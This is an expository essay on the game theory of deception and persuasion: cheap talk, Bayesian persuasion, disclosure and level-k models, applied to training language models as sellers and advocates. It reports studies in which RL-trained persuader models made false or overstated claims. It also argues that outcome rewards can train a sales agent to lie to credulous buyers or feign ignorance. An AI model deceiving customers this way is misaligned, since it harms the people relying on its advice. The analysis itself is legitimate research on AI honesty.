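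Any way of informing the receiver, honest or not, has a lowest payoff that its messages can give the sender. In general, if that payoff is higher than the sender would get without communication, the sender can achieve it in some equilibrium. Revealing the better reform gives the think tank a payoff of 1 or 2, so it can secure 1.

Wolitzky doubts that these equilibria are robust, because they rely on senders letting their messages depend on facts they do not care about. If the two-product seller slightly preferred one product and the buyer did not know it, that preference could determine the recommendation instead. An outcome reward for any sale has the same weakness, because a trained agent gets nothing extra for naming the better product.

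### The sales game without commitment or reputation

The seller with one used car fails Lipnowski and Ravid's test. The buyer starts with a probability of 0.3 that the car is good and needs at least 0.5 to buy. Under Bayes' rule, the buyer's probabilities after the different messages must average 0.3, so at least one message leaves the buyer at 0.3 or below and doesn't lead to a sale. All the messages the seller uses must be equally profitable, so none of them leads to a sale.

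If buyers believed the word "good", sellers of bad cars would say it too, so the word would leave the probability at 0.3 and buyers would refuse. Words could still carry a little information in some equilibria, because a seller who cannot make a sale has no reason to prefer one word over another, but no word can raise the probability to 0.5.

Both players earn zero. If the buyer could rely on the seller to tell the truth, each would earn 0.3 on average from the sale of good cars. An honest seller therefore loses as much as a dishonest one from the temptation to sell bad cars.

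In this equilibrium, the advantage d of saying "good" over saying "bad" is zero for the owner of a bad car, so training on sales would neither strengthen nor weaken the lie. If the buyer instead believed whatever the seller said, d would be 1. The model doesn't support the claim that outcome rewards always select for lies, but it doesn't show that they select for honesty either.

### False beliefs and false statements

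In the example with b = 0.1, θ does average 0.65 across the occasions when the receiver hears "high". The model rules out systematic false belief, but only by assuming that the receiver understands the sender's strategy. Actual listeners may not have worked out how a speaker behaves.

As with the poker bluff, a receiver who understands the strategy can still do badly in a particular case. When θ is 0.35, "high" leads the receiver to choose 0.65, which is off by 0.30, while "low" would have led to 0.15, which is off by 0.20. By Sobel's definitions, "high" is damaging in this state but not deceptive, because after "low" the receiver would have assigned the true state zero probability.

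We cannot tell from the model whether the sender lies, because its words have no fixed meaning. Farrell and Rabin note that the job applicant Sally could just as well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided the firm understood the code. Similarly, a sender at 0.35 could say "between 0.3 and 1", which is literally true, or "0.65", which is literally false. If the receiver interprets both as "high", they are equivalent in the model.

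A student in the MIT lecture asked whether the sender would sometimes be lying when it said "high". The lecturer said no, because the message only indicates which side of the boundary the state is on. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, make this reading explicit by stipulating that each message stands for a set of possible states. The informed sender then never states a falsehood but does withhold part of the truth, which they call a lie of omission. Blume and colleagues also use messages without prior meaning, and they conclude that deception has no content in such a model. Sobel's definition of deception still applies, though, because it depends only on a comparison of beliefs.

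### Language models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models the sender's role. Each prompt stated θ, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for one short message. Of the three main versions of the prompt, one was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stressed honesty. Each model saw the same 200 states at each of five levels of bias. Including some later additions, the study collected 39,569 messages.

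The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned from the collected messages how to estimate θ. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (which of 20 equal bands contains θ). The scores below pool seven models and the three main prompts. They exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Language models' score |
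|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, which fits Crawford and Sobel's theory, but they still revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. At a bias of 0.12, their score was about 4.5 times the equilibrium value. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game also often reveal more than the theory predicts, and that simulated learning algorithms tend to reveal less as bias rises.

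The models typically reported the state plus their bias (θ + b) rather than an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The statistical receiver learned to subtract the bias, so the exaggeration gained the sender nothing. It made a negligible difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the model to maximize its payoff.

When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the standard formula from their training data. As a check, the researchers also gave the models an impossible number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected it in 9% to 35% of its messages by giving an interval from the true equilibrium,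 while the other models rarely or never corrected it.

Using intervals would not have helped the sender in this experiment. At a bias of 0.12, a sender who reveals everything to the statistical receiver has an average loss of 0.014, compared with 0.050 for one who uses the equilibrium intervals. The hint about the number of intervals raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. So the results do not show what these models would do if vagueness helped the sender, or after training on the sender's payoff.

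These results also do not show that the models were honest. If the state is 0.40, a message that says only "0.52" is false as a report of the state but not as a recommended action, and the neutral prompt did not specify which the number should be. A receiver who took it as the state would choose 0.52, the action that a sender with a bias of 0.12 wants. The statistical receiver could correct for this because it had seen enough of the models' messages, but a person asking for advice once could not.

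## Influencing a rational listener without saying anything false

With cheap talk alone, the seller in the sales game cannot sell any cars. The seller does much better with commitment, which means that it fixes a rule for what it will say before it learns the facts, and the buyer knows it will follow that rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far a sender with commitment can influence a receiver who understands the rule and updates their beliefs correctly.

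Their leading example is the prosecutor and judge, which uses the same numbers as the sales game, with guilt in place of a good car. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order or what to ask an expert witness, and must report the result honestly. The prosecutor starts out knowing no more than the judge, so any influence comes from choosing what the court will find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply the model to lobbyists and salespeople. A car dealer, for example, could choose how strict an inspection to use.

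### A rule that doubles sales

Suppose the seller commits to recommending every good car and a share x of the bad ones, picked at random. After a recommendation, the buyer's probability that the car is good is

P(good | recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The buyer buys only if a recommended car has at least a 0.5 chance of being good, so 0.7x can be at most 0.3, and x at most 3/7. At that limit, the seller recommends 60 of every 100 cars, 30 good and 30 bad, and all 60 sell. The other 40 are all bad, and nobody buys them.

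| Share of bad cars recommended | Buyer's belief after a recommendation | Cars sold | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full honesty) | 1.00 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 44% | 0.16 |
| 3/7 (about 43%) | 0.50 | 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0% | 0 |

The seller's average payoff equals the share of cars sold, so the best rule earns it 0.6, twice what it would earn with full honesty. The extra 0.3 comes entirely from the buyer, because the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1 on each bad car sold.

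If the seller recommends exactly 3/7 of the bad cars, the buyer is indifferent and buys only because the game assumes so. The seller could recommend 40% of the bad cars instead, which would keep the buyer's belief that a recommended car is good just above 0.5 and still sell 58% of all cars. Recommending too many bad cars loses far more sales, since a buyer who knows that the seller recommends half of them buys nothing.

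### The concave envelope

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general problem geometrically, using a graph of the seller's payoff against the buyer's belief q. The payoff is 0 for every belief below 0.5 and 1 from there on. With no information, the buyer's belief stays at 0.3, where the seller's payoff is 0.

A rule for revealing information can leave the buyer with one of several beliefs. As before, these beliefs must average 0.3, weighted by how often each occurs. A seller who can commit to a rule can produce any distribution of beliefs with that average. If there are two possible beliefs, a straight line joins their points on the graph, and its height at a belief of 0.3 is the seller's average payoff.

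Full honesty leads to beliefs of 0 and 1. The line between those two points has a height of 0.3 above a belief of 0.3. The 3/7 rule leads to beliefs of 0 and 0.5, and its line is steeper, with a height of 0.6. No other line between points on the graph is higher there. Finding the highest line for every possible starting belief gives the concave envelope, the lowest curve that stays on or above the graph and never bends upwards. In the sales game it is

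V(q) = 2q for q below 0.5, and V(q) = 1 from 0.5 upwards

The seller could therefore sell 20% of all its cars if 10% were good, and 90% if 45% were good. Once half the cars are good, the buyer buys without any information, so the seller has nothing to gain from persuasion.

The seller gains because the buyer's decision changes abruptly at 0.5. Suppose instead that a company ordered cars in proportion to its belief that they were good, so ten if it was certain and three at a belief of 0.3. Its average order would be three under every rule, because its beliefs must average 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the prosecutor may benefit as long as the judge's action is not linear in her beliefs.

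### Is "recommended" a lie?

Whether the seller lies depends on what the word means to both sides. If it means "this car is good", the seller lies about 30 of every 100 cars. If it means "this car passed our inspection", and the inspection passes every good car and three in seven bad ones, the seller always tells the truth.

The word also differs from Crawford and Sobel's vague interval messages, because it rules out neither a good car nor a bad one. The buyer learns from it only by knowing how often each kind of car gets a recommendation.

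Sobel's definition of deception compares the beliefs that messages produce instead of their meanings. When the car is bad, a recommendation leaves the buyer's probability of a bad car at 0.5, while withholding it would have raised that probability to 1. A seller who knows the car is bad and can withhold the recommendation therefore deceives the buyer, and also damages them, since the buyer loses 1 on the purchase. A seller who only passes on an inspection result they cannot change has no other message to send, so under this definition they do not deceive the buyer, even though they chose a lenient inspection. Kartik and colleagues would find no deception in either case, because the buyer correctly believes that half the recommended cars are good.

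The buyer's average payoff is zero, the same as with no information. As with cheap talk, any receiver who understands the rule and updates correctly is on average no worse off than with no information. But the buyer gets none of the 0.3 that full honesty would bring, and half of those who follow a recommendation end up with a bad car they would not otherwise have bought.

### Facts that the buyer can check

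Even without commitment, a seller can inform buyers if they can verify what it shows them. In the standard disclosure models, the sender may stay silent but cannot lie. Jiang explains in *Module 4* of a Duke University course that this amounts to assuming an infinite cost of lying. Jiang considers the assumption reasonable for somewhat verifiable information, such as the reports that US companies file about major events. It fits managers' earnings forecasts less well, because US law gives these some protection from liability.

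The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed why silence may not help a sender in such a setting. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000. Its owner can show buyers an inspection report that proves the value, or withhold it. Buyers pay whatever they expect the car to be worth.

If every owner withheld their report, buyers would pay the average of $3,000. The owners of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars would then do better by showing their reports. Once they do, the cars without a report are worth $2,000 on average, so the owner of the $3,000 car shows the report too. That lowers the average to $1,500, and the owner of the $2,000 car follows. Only the owner of the worst car has no reason to show a report, so buyers treat silence as proof of the lowest value. Economists call this process unravelling.

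Vague but true statements work no better. If an owner proves only that a car is worth "at least $2,000", buyers reason that anyone who could prove more would have done so, so they pay $2,000.

In the sales game, suppose the owner of a good car can prove its quality with a certificate. Such owners show the certificate, buyers refuse every car without one, and 30% of cars sell. The buyer and the seller each earn 0.3, as they would under full honesty, although the seller has made no commitment and cares only about sales. A seller who could commit would prefer a lenient inspection to a conclusive certificate, because the lenient inspection would earn the seller 0.6.

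Unravelling stops early if buyers doubt whether the seller has the information. Suppose half of all owners have no report, whatever their car is worth, and cannot prove that they have none. A seller who shows no report may then simply not have one. In equilibrium, buyers pay about $2,570 for a car without a report. Owners of $3,000 cars still show their reports, but owners of $1,000 and $2,000 cars hide theirs and sell for more than their cars are worth. On average, owners without a report lose out, because their cars are worth an average of $3,000.

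Feigning ignorance can benefit a speaker when the listener cannot tell what the speaker knows. A customer often cannot tell whether a sales chatbot has access to a car's repair history, so "I don't have that information" may be true or may conceal bad news.

A fee for disclosure has a similar effect. If showing a report cost $600, the owner of a $2,000 car would net $1,400 by showing it, and would do better to stay silent and accept $1,500. The argument also works only if buyers realize that something is missing. Viewers of Machinima's paid video reviews had no particular reason to suspect a payment, so they could not draw the right conclusion from the reviewers' silence.

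### Can a trained model commit itself?

A language model resembles Kamenica and Gentzkow's committed sender in one respect, because its rule for replying is fixed before any particular customer arrives. Once training ends, the probability of each possible reply to each set of facts stays the same unless the developer changes the model or its instructions. If millions of people use the same model, reviewers can compare its recommendations with how the products turned out. Buyers could then learn that only half the recommended cars are good, and interpret the recommendation accordingly.

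The rule must be fixed, and the buyer must also know what it is. The company running a model can change the model's instructions or replace it without telling anyone, and evidence about the old version may then mislead customers about the new one.

Continued training on single conversations also pushes the model away from the rule. Suppose buyers expect the 3/7 rule and buy every car the seller recommends. The advantage d of recommending a bad car is then 1, so training makes the seller recommend bad cars more often.

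When the seller reaches 50%, it sells 65 cars out of every 100 for as long as buyers still expect the old rule. Of these, 35 are bad, so buyers now lose on average. Once buyers discover the new rate, they put the probability of a good car at 0.46 and stop buying. The seller then earns nothing, but this loss occurs in later conversations, so it did not reduce the reward for the earlier ones.

A developer could avoid this problem by scoring the whole rule instead of each sale. This would mean measuring how often the model recommends bad cars, giving a simulated buyer the correct belief for that rate, and rewarding average sales. The score would rise until the rate reached 3/7 and drop to zero above it. The best rule under this score would still recommend bad cars, because commitment makes a seller's word only as reliable as suits the seller. Repeated dealings can also commit a seller who cares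 enough about future sales.

### Training a model to change opinions

Two studies have trained language models in games based on Bayesian persuasion. The earlier one, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), took claims from four collections of arguments and online debates. A sender model argued for each claim, and a receiver model rated its own support for the claim from 1 to 7. The sender's reward was the rise in that rating. Training changed only the sender, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and not the receiver, a larger Llama model.

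The table gives the average rise in support after three rounds of argument. PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Receiver | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B (new to the sender) | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (new to the sender) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

After a single round, the trained sender moved the familiar receiver by only 0.03 points. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, gained 1.27 over three rounds against the same receiver without this training. But the small model's gains carried over to unfamiliar receivers, so it had learned more than one listener's quirks.

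Cheng and You's experiment does not establish that this kind of influence works "without resorting to deception", as they describe it. In the theory, the receiver knows the sender's rule, but in the experiment the receiver had no way to learn it. They told the receiver in its instructions that the sender "still uses the information objectively", but the sender's reward gave it no reason to do so.

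The receivers' behaviour also raises doubts about whether they were rational. A rational listener with accurate starting beliefs should not move towards the speaker's side on average, since its later beliefs must average out to its earlier ones. Mistral-7B moved by 1.21 points after one argument from the untrained sender, which suggests it was more compliant than rational. However, Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge 149 transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 persuading the Llama receiver. The judges found the direction of the receiver's changes in belief reasonable in 77% of cases after the first round and 85% after the third. They did not assess whether the speaker's statements were true.

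Cheng and You did not measure truthfulness, and many of the claims were matters of opinion. One of their sample dialogues, however, concerns the fact that ice melts when heated. The untrained sender gave a short, accurate explanation, and the receiver stayed neutral. After PPO training, the sender gave a longer explanation, which included the false statement that further heating gradually raises the melting point. The receiver then leaned towards accepting the claim, so it ended up closer to the truth even though the explanation was partly false. The sender's reward did not depend on whether its statements were true or whether the receiver's belief was accurate. A single example cannot show whether training made such errors more common.

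### Training a model to win convictions

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) again used a courtroom setting in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They took historical trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had a language model divide the testimony into separate pieces of evidence. A sender argued for the prosecution over three rounds. GPT-5-mini played the court, starting with a probability of 0.5 that the defendant was guilty. The sender's reward was the court's final probability of guilt minus 0.5, so it could not exceed 0.5.

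Cheng and colleagues trained one version of each sender against courts instructed to follow Bayes' rule. They trained another against a mixture of courts that followed Bayes' rule and courts that made typical human errors, such as clinging to their starting belief or giving evidence too much or too little weight.

In the sales game, such errors change how many bad cars the seller can recommend. If the buyer moves only halfway from the starting belief of 0.3 to the correct one, the seller can recommend only about 18% of the bad cars. This stubbornness protects the buyer, who gains 0.17 on average. If the buyer instead counts the evidence twice, the seller can recommend about 65% of the bad cars, and the buyer loses 0.16 on average, which is worse than having no information at all.

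The results below are average rises in the probability of guilt, measured on 100 games with a mixture of courts.

| Sender | Before training | Trained on Bayesian courts | Trained on mixed courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 |

All three senders trained on mixed courts scored higher than an untrained GPT-5-mini in the same role (0.406). Cheng and colleagues also tested the senders on courts whose errors they estimated from real Old Bailey verdicts. Mixed training again helped Llama (0.440 against 0.257) and Qwen (0.344 against 0.204), but Mistral did slightly worse with it (0.390 against 0.419).

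The supposedly Bayesian courts were easy to persuade. Trained senders, acting as prosecutors, raised the courts' estimated probability of guilt by 0.43 to 0.50 on average, to between 0.93 and 1. If the courts' starting estimate of 0.5 had been accurate, correct updating would have left them at 0.5 on average, however skilfully the prosecutors argued. Unless nearly all the defendants were guilty, these courts failed to allow for the prosecutors' incentive to make every defendant look guilty.

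Cheng and colleagues told the senders to present only the evidence supplied, but they report no check on whether the senders obeyed. They attribute the benefit of mixed training to better argument, such as explaining causal links and answering objections in advance. Their sample speeches also contain overstatement. A sender trained on Bayesian courts called a servant's pawning of some silver "irrefutable" evidence of theft, although the pawning took place twelve days before the alleged theft. A sender trained on mixed courts told the court that a "prosecution strength" of 0.9 showed high confidence in the reliability of one witness's evidence, but the number was another model's rating of how strongly that evidence pointed to guilt.

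The trial records include the verdicts, so researchers could test whether training also made senders better at persuading a court to convict people the original jury acquitted. Cheng and colleagues report only the average change in belief across all the cases they tested.

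## Lying to receivers who believe what they are told

The models of cheap talk and persuasion assume that every receiver understands how the sender chooses its messages. Many real receivers do not, and a sender who meets enough credulous ones can profit by lying. Some models explain credulity by assuming that people reason only a few steps ahead. Others mix credulous receivers with sophisticated ones, who know the sender's incentives and interpret messages accordingly.

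### Reasoning a few steps ahead

*Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) describes "level-k" models, which start from a naive picture of how other players behave, called level 0. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In experiments, most people stop after a few steps. In the related cognitive hierarchy models, each player expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels.

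In games without messages, level-0 players are usually assumed to choose at random. When players can talk, Crawford instead assumes that level-0 senders tell the truth and level-0 receivers believe what they hear. He argues that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first work out what it means and only then consider the speaker's motives.

Take the adviser who wants an action 0.1 above the true state θ. Crawford's scheme gives the following behaviour, where m is the message:

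| Level | Sender reports | Receiver chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ | m |
| 1 | θ + 0.1 | m − 0.1 |
| 2 | θ + 0.2 | m − 0.2 |

This is the same escalation that rules out full honesty in equilibrium, except that each player stops after a fixed number of steps. If a level-2 sender meets a credulous receiver when θ is 0.4, the sender reports 0.6 and the receiver chooses 0.6, which is higher than even the sender wants. These players understand the payoffs and respond sensibly to their beliefs, but their beliefs about each other are often wrong. Their messages are also more precise than any equilibrium allows, because the sender adds a fixed amount to the truth instead of naming an interval.

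A true signal can deceive someone who expects a lie. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which General Kongming waits in ambush beside a bad road and lights campfires there. His fleeing enemy, Cao Cao, assumes the fires are a trick to keep him off that road, so he takes it and is caught. Crawford places Cao Cao at level 2 and Kongming at level 3.

### The feint at Calais

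Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais, then landed in Normandy. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) uses a model, which also appears in his 2001 lecture slides, to explain why the Germans trusted such an easily faked signal from an enemy. It also explains why the Allies, if they expected the deception to work, did not feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the better target.

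The sender announces a target, and then both sides choose their actions at the same time. In the table, surprise at Calais is worth 1.4, Crawford's illustrative value.

| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | Allies 1.4, Germans −1.4 | Both 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | Both 0 | Allies 1, Germans −1 |

If both sides are known to be sophisticated, the announcement conveys no information and both choose at random. The Allies attack Calais with probability 0.42 and gain 0.58 on average.

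Crawford adds simpler players to both sides. The simple senders all attack Calais, but some announce their target truthfully and others lie about it. Some of the simple receivers believe the announcement, and others assume the opposite. Neither player can see the other's type.

Suppose that 20% of senders are truthful, 60% are liars and 20% are sophisticated. Among receivers, 30% are believers, 10% are inverters and 60% are sophisticated. In equilibrium, the sophisticated sender announces Calais and attacks Normandy.

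A sophisticated receiver who hears "Calais" knows that the sender is equally likely to be truthful or sophisticated. Defending Calais loses 1 half the time, an average of 0.5. Defending Normandy loses 1.4 half the time, an average of 0.7. The receiver therefore defends Calais, even though this is what the sophisticated sender wants. If the receiver hears "Normandy", the sender must be a liar who will attack Calais, so the receiver defends Calais in that case too.

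The sophisticated sender has four options against these receivers:

| Announcement | Attack | Receivers caught out | Sender's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 0.90 |
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 0.70 |
| Normandy | Calais | Believers | 0.42 |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters | 0.14 |

Calais is the more valuable target, but sophisticated receivers always defend it. The sender therefore does best by attacking Normandy and choosing the announcement that also misleads the believers.

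Sophisticated receivers defend the wrong place against a sophisticated sender, but they have no false belief. They correctly see an even chance of each attack and accept the smaller risk. Crawford's published summary says that rational players "are not themselves fooled" in such cases. Sophisticated receivers lose 0.2 on average, compared with 0.58 in the game without simple players. Believers lose 1.04 on average, mostly to the liars.

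The result depends on the mix of players. If about two thirds of receivers were believers, the sophisticated sender would do better to announce Normandy and attack Calais. With the original receivers, if sophisticated senders outnumbered truthful ones by more than 1.4 to one, the message "Calais" would no longer be a reliable enough sign of an attack there, so sophisticated players would go back to choosing at random and the average gain would return to 0.58.

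### Exaggerating to a mixed audience

A financial analyst speaks to many investors at once, some credulous and some not, and may care only about how the market responds overall. Kartik and colleagues work out what such a sender will say. Here q is the share of credulous receivers rather than the buyer's belief.

Credulous receivers choose the action m that the message names. Suppose that sophisticated receivers can work out the true state θ from the message, and choose θ. The average response is then

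qm + (1 − q)θ

The sender wants this average to equal θ + b, where b is its bias. Setting the two equal gives

m = θ + b/q

If b is 0.1 and q is 0.2, the sender overstates the truth by 0.5. When the state is 0.4, it reports 0.9. Credulous receivers choose 0.9, while sophisticated ones subtract 0.5 and choose 0.4. The average choice is 0.5, which is what the sender wants. The sender has no reason to change its message, so this is an equilibrium.

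The exaggeration grows as credulous receivers become rarer, because fewer people have to move the average by the same amount. The table shows the results for b = 0.1, with losses measured as squared errors.

| Credulous share q | Overstatement | Loss of each credulous receiver | Average loss over all receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
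| 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 0.20 |

Even the average loss over all receivers rises as the share of credulous receivers falls. Sophisticated receivers lose nothing, since they learn the state exactly. They do better than in Crawford and Sobel's model, where the sender reveals only an interval containing the state.

An inflated statement is a lie to everyone, but it creates false beliefs only among the credulous. In the model without credulous receivers, a firm would want to remove its own bias, because the bias only makes its advice less informative. When some receivers are credulous, the firm gains from misleading them and may keep the bias. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible case for compulsory "Chinese walls" between a bank's research and investment-banking divisions, which would protect credulous investors without harming sophisticated ones.

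### When the scale has a top

*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) models a sender facing a single receiver, who is credulous with probability q. If the state has no upper limit, the sender again overstates by b/q, but for a different reason. With b = 0.1, q = 0.2 and θ = 0.4, the sender reports 0.9 and wants the receiver to choose 0.5. A credulous receiver chooses 0.9, which is 0.4 too high, and a sophisticated receiver chooses 0.4, which is 0.1 too low. A higher report would worsen the result with a credulous receiver and improve it with a sophisticated one. Weighted by their probabilities, these two effects cancel, since 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 × 0.1.

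A credulous receiver thus limits how much the sender exaggerates. Kartik and colleagues note that there need not be any real chance that the receiver is credulous, as long as the sender believes they might be.

The brake fails near the top of a limited scale. If states and messages run from 0 to 1, a sender cannot overstate by 0.5 once the state passes 0.5, because no message is higher than 1. Ottaviani and Squintani find an equilibrium in which the sender overstates low states in a way that still reveals them exactly, and groups high states together.

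When b = 0.1 and the receiver is credulous with probability one half, the sender reports θ + 0.2 for states up to 0.76 and reports 1 for all higher states. At 0.76, the sender is indifferent between reporting 0.96 and reporting 1. A sophisticated receiver learns the exact state 76% of the time and otherwise chooses 0.88, the midpoint of the interval from 0.76 to 1.

The average loss is 0.035 for a credulous receiver and 0.001 for a sophisticated one. If every receiver were credulous, the average loss would be only about 0.009, because an adviser whom everyone believes adds 0.1 to the truth and otherwise passes on everything it knows. When every receiver is sophisticated, the average loss is 0.031 in the most informative equilibrium.

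Warning people about biased advice can therefore backfire. If half of a fully credulous audience becomes sophisticated, that half benefits, but the loss to those who remain credulous nearly quadruples. Ottaviani and Squintani recommend reducing the sender's bias instead, for example by cutting links between experts and interest groups.

Crawford and Sobel's interval equilibria can also exist when a small share of receivers are credulous, but only if sophisticated receivers interpret unexpected messages strangely. They must take an unusually low message as a sign that the best action is higher than usual, and an unusually high one as a sign that it is lower.

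### The sales game with credulous buyers

In the sales game, 30% of cars are good. Suppose a share q of buyers believe whatever the seller says, while the rest know the seller's incentives. The seller cannot tell the two groups apart.

A seller who always says "good" sells to every credulous buyer. Sophisticated buyers learn nothing from the word, so they keep their belief at 0.3 and refuse. The seller's average payoff is therefore q.

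This is an equilibrium for any positive q. A seller who admits that a car is bad sells it to nobody, while one who calls it good sells it to a share q of buyers. The advantage d of the lie is therefore q instead of zero, so training on sales strengthens the lie even if only one buyer in a hundred is credulous.

No other equilibrium earns the seller more. As in the game without credulous buyers, at least one message the seller uses fails to persuade sophisticated buyers, so it sells at most to the credulous ones. Every message the seller uses must earn the same, so none can earn more than selling to the credulous buyers alone.

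If more than 30% of buyers are credulous, lying earns more than credible honesty, which earns 0.3. If more than 60% are credulous, lying earns more than even the best rule available with commitment, which earns 0.6.

When fewer than 30% of buyers are credulous, the seller would do better if every buyer could trust it. But a seller that cannot prove its honesty still gains from each lie about a bad car. If 10% of buyers are credulous, the seller earns only 0.1. Rewarding a seller for the outcome of single sales can therefore train it to follow a policy that earns less than honesty would if buyers had reason to believe the seller.

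Credulous buyers buy every car they are offered and lose 0.4 each on average. Sophisticated buyers earn zero, as they do when nobody is credulous. Unlike the analyst, the seller does not tell a bigger lie when the credulous share is smaller, because the seller has only one false claim to make. A partner model that is kept frozen during training may also act as a credulous buyer, but how credulous language models are has to be measured.

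### How people play these games

Behavior in laboratory experiments falls between full belief and full suspicion. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory with paid volunteers. As the theory predicts, senders revealed less as the conflict of interest grew. But their messages were more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than it predicts. Average payoffs were still close to the equilibrium prediction. Exaggeration was also common. Ottaviani and Squintani report that senders chose the highest message, 9, in 57% of cases when the bias was large.

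In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) modelled their experiment on the case of Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who publicly recommended an internet stock that he disparaged in private e-mails. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to the receiver, who then chose one. The receiver earned most by matching the true number. The sender earned most when the receiver's choice equalled the true number plus a bias of 0, 1 or 2, which both players knew. In the main version, students played 45 rounds with changing partners.

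When the bias was 0, senders almost always told the truth and receivers believed them. When the bias was positive, senders reported the lowest number in only 8% of rounds, though it was the true number about a fifth of the time. With a bias of 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the receiver's choice is uncorrelated with the true number, but the actual correlation was about 0.3.

Wang and colleagues classified each sender by the rule that best fitted their messages:

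| Type of sender | Share |
|---|---|
| Level 0 (tells the truth) | 18% |
| Level 1 | 25% |
| Level 2 | 25% |
| Sophisticated (responds best to how receivers actually behave) | 14% |
| Equilibrium | 18% |

In this experiment, half the senders exaggerated by one or two steps, and fewer than a fifth fitted equilibrium play. Receivers also trusted the senders too much. Crawford notes that when the bias was positive, they chose higher numbers than would have been best given how the senders behaved.

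*Why Lying Pays* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2005) used a simpler game in which the gain from a lie can be calculated directly. The sender was type A or type B with equal probability and claimed to be one or the other. The receiver then chose X, Y or Z. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Type B | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |

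A receiver does best to choose X if it is sure it faces type A, Y if it is sure it faces type B, and Z if it is unsure. Type A wants the receiver to recognize it, and type B does not. In every equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing useful and chooses Z.

Over 156 plays, type B senders lied 54 times out of 78. At that rate of lying, X was worth about 2.6 on average to receivers, and Z was worth 3. Yet receivers chose Z only about half the time, and about a third of those who heard "I am type A" believed it and chose X.

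These responses made lying profitable. A type B sender who claimed to be type A earned about 3.4 on average, compared with 2.8 for admitting the truth. The advantage d was therefore about 0.6, though part of it came from receivers playing safe more often rather than fully believing the lie. Of the thirteen players for whom Kawagoe and Takizawa had individual records, four tended to hide their type as senders but often believed other people's messages as receivers.

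Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, identify two main regularities in 25 years of such experiments. One is overcommunication, and the other is that messages become less informative as interests diverge. They also ask whether the narrow choice of messages in most experiments is adequate for studying how people communicate.

The size of the effect varies with the design. In Taiwan, Hsieh and Wang (2016, *Cheap Talk Games*) repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment and again found overcommunication with five possible numbers, but behaviour closer to equilibrium with three.

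Receivers may become less credulous with experience, though the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues saw only a slight drift towards equilibrium over 45 rounds, and Kawagoe and Takizawa saw no convergence over 13. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders competed to influence one receiver; exaggeration grew over time and communication began to break down. Crawford presents level-k as a model of how people respond to a new situation rather than how they behave after long practice. It therefore fits a customer who meets a sales agent once better than a purchasing manager who deals with the same agent every week.

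### Is the starting point chosen to fit the data?

A level-k model's predictions can vary widely with the assumed behaviour of level 0, so a researcher who chooses level 0 after seeing the results can explain almost anything. Vadovic (2017) raised this problem in comments on another communication experiment. He thought a random level 0 was too naive and considered one that follows its private signal. This assumption predicts that level-1 senders will claim the favourable signal whenever they can, but the data did not show these misreports.

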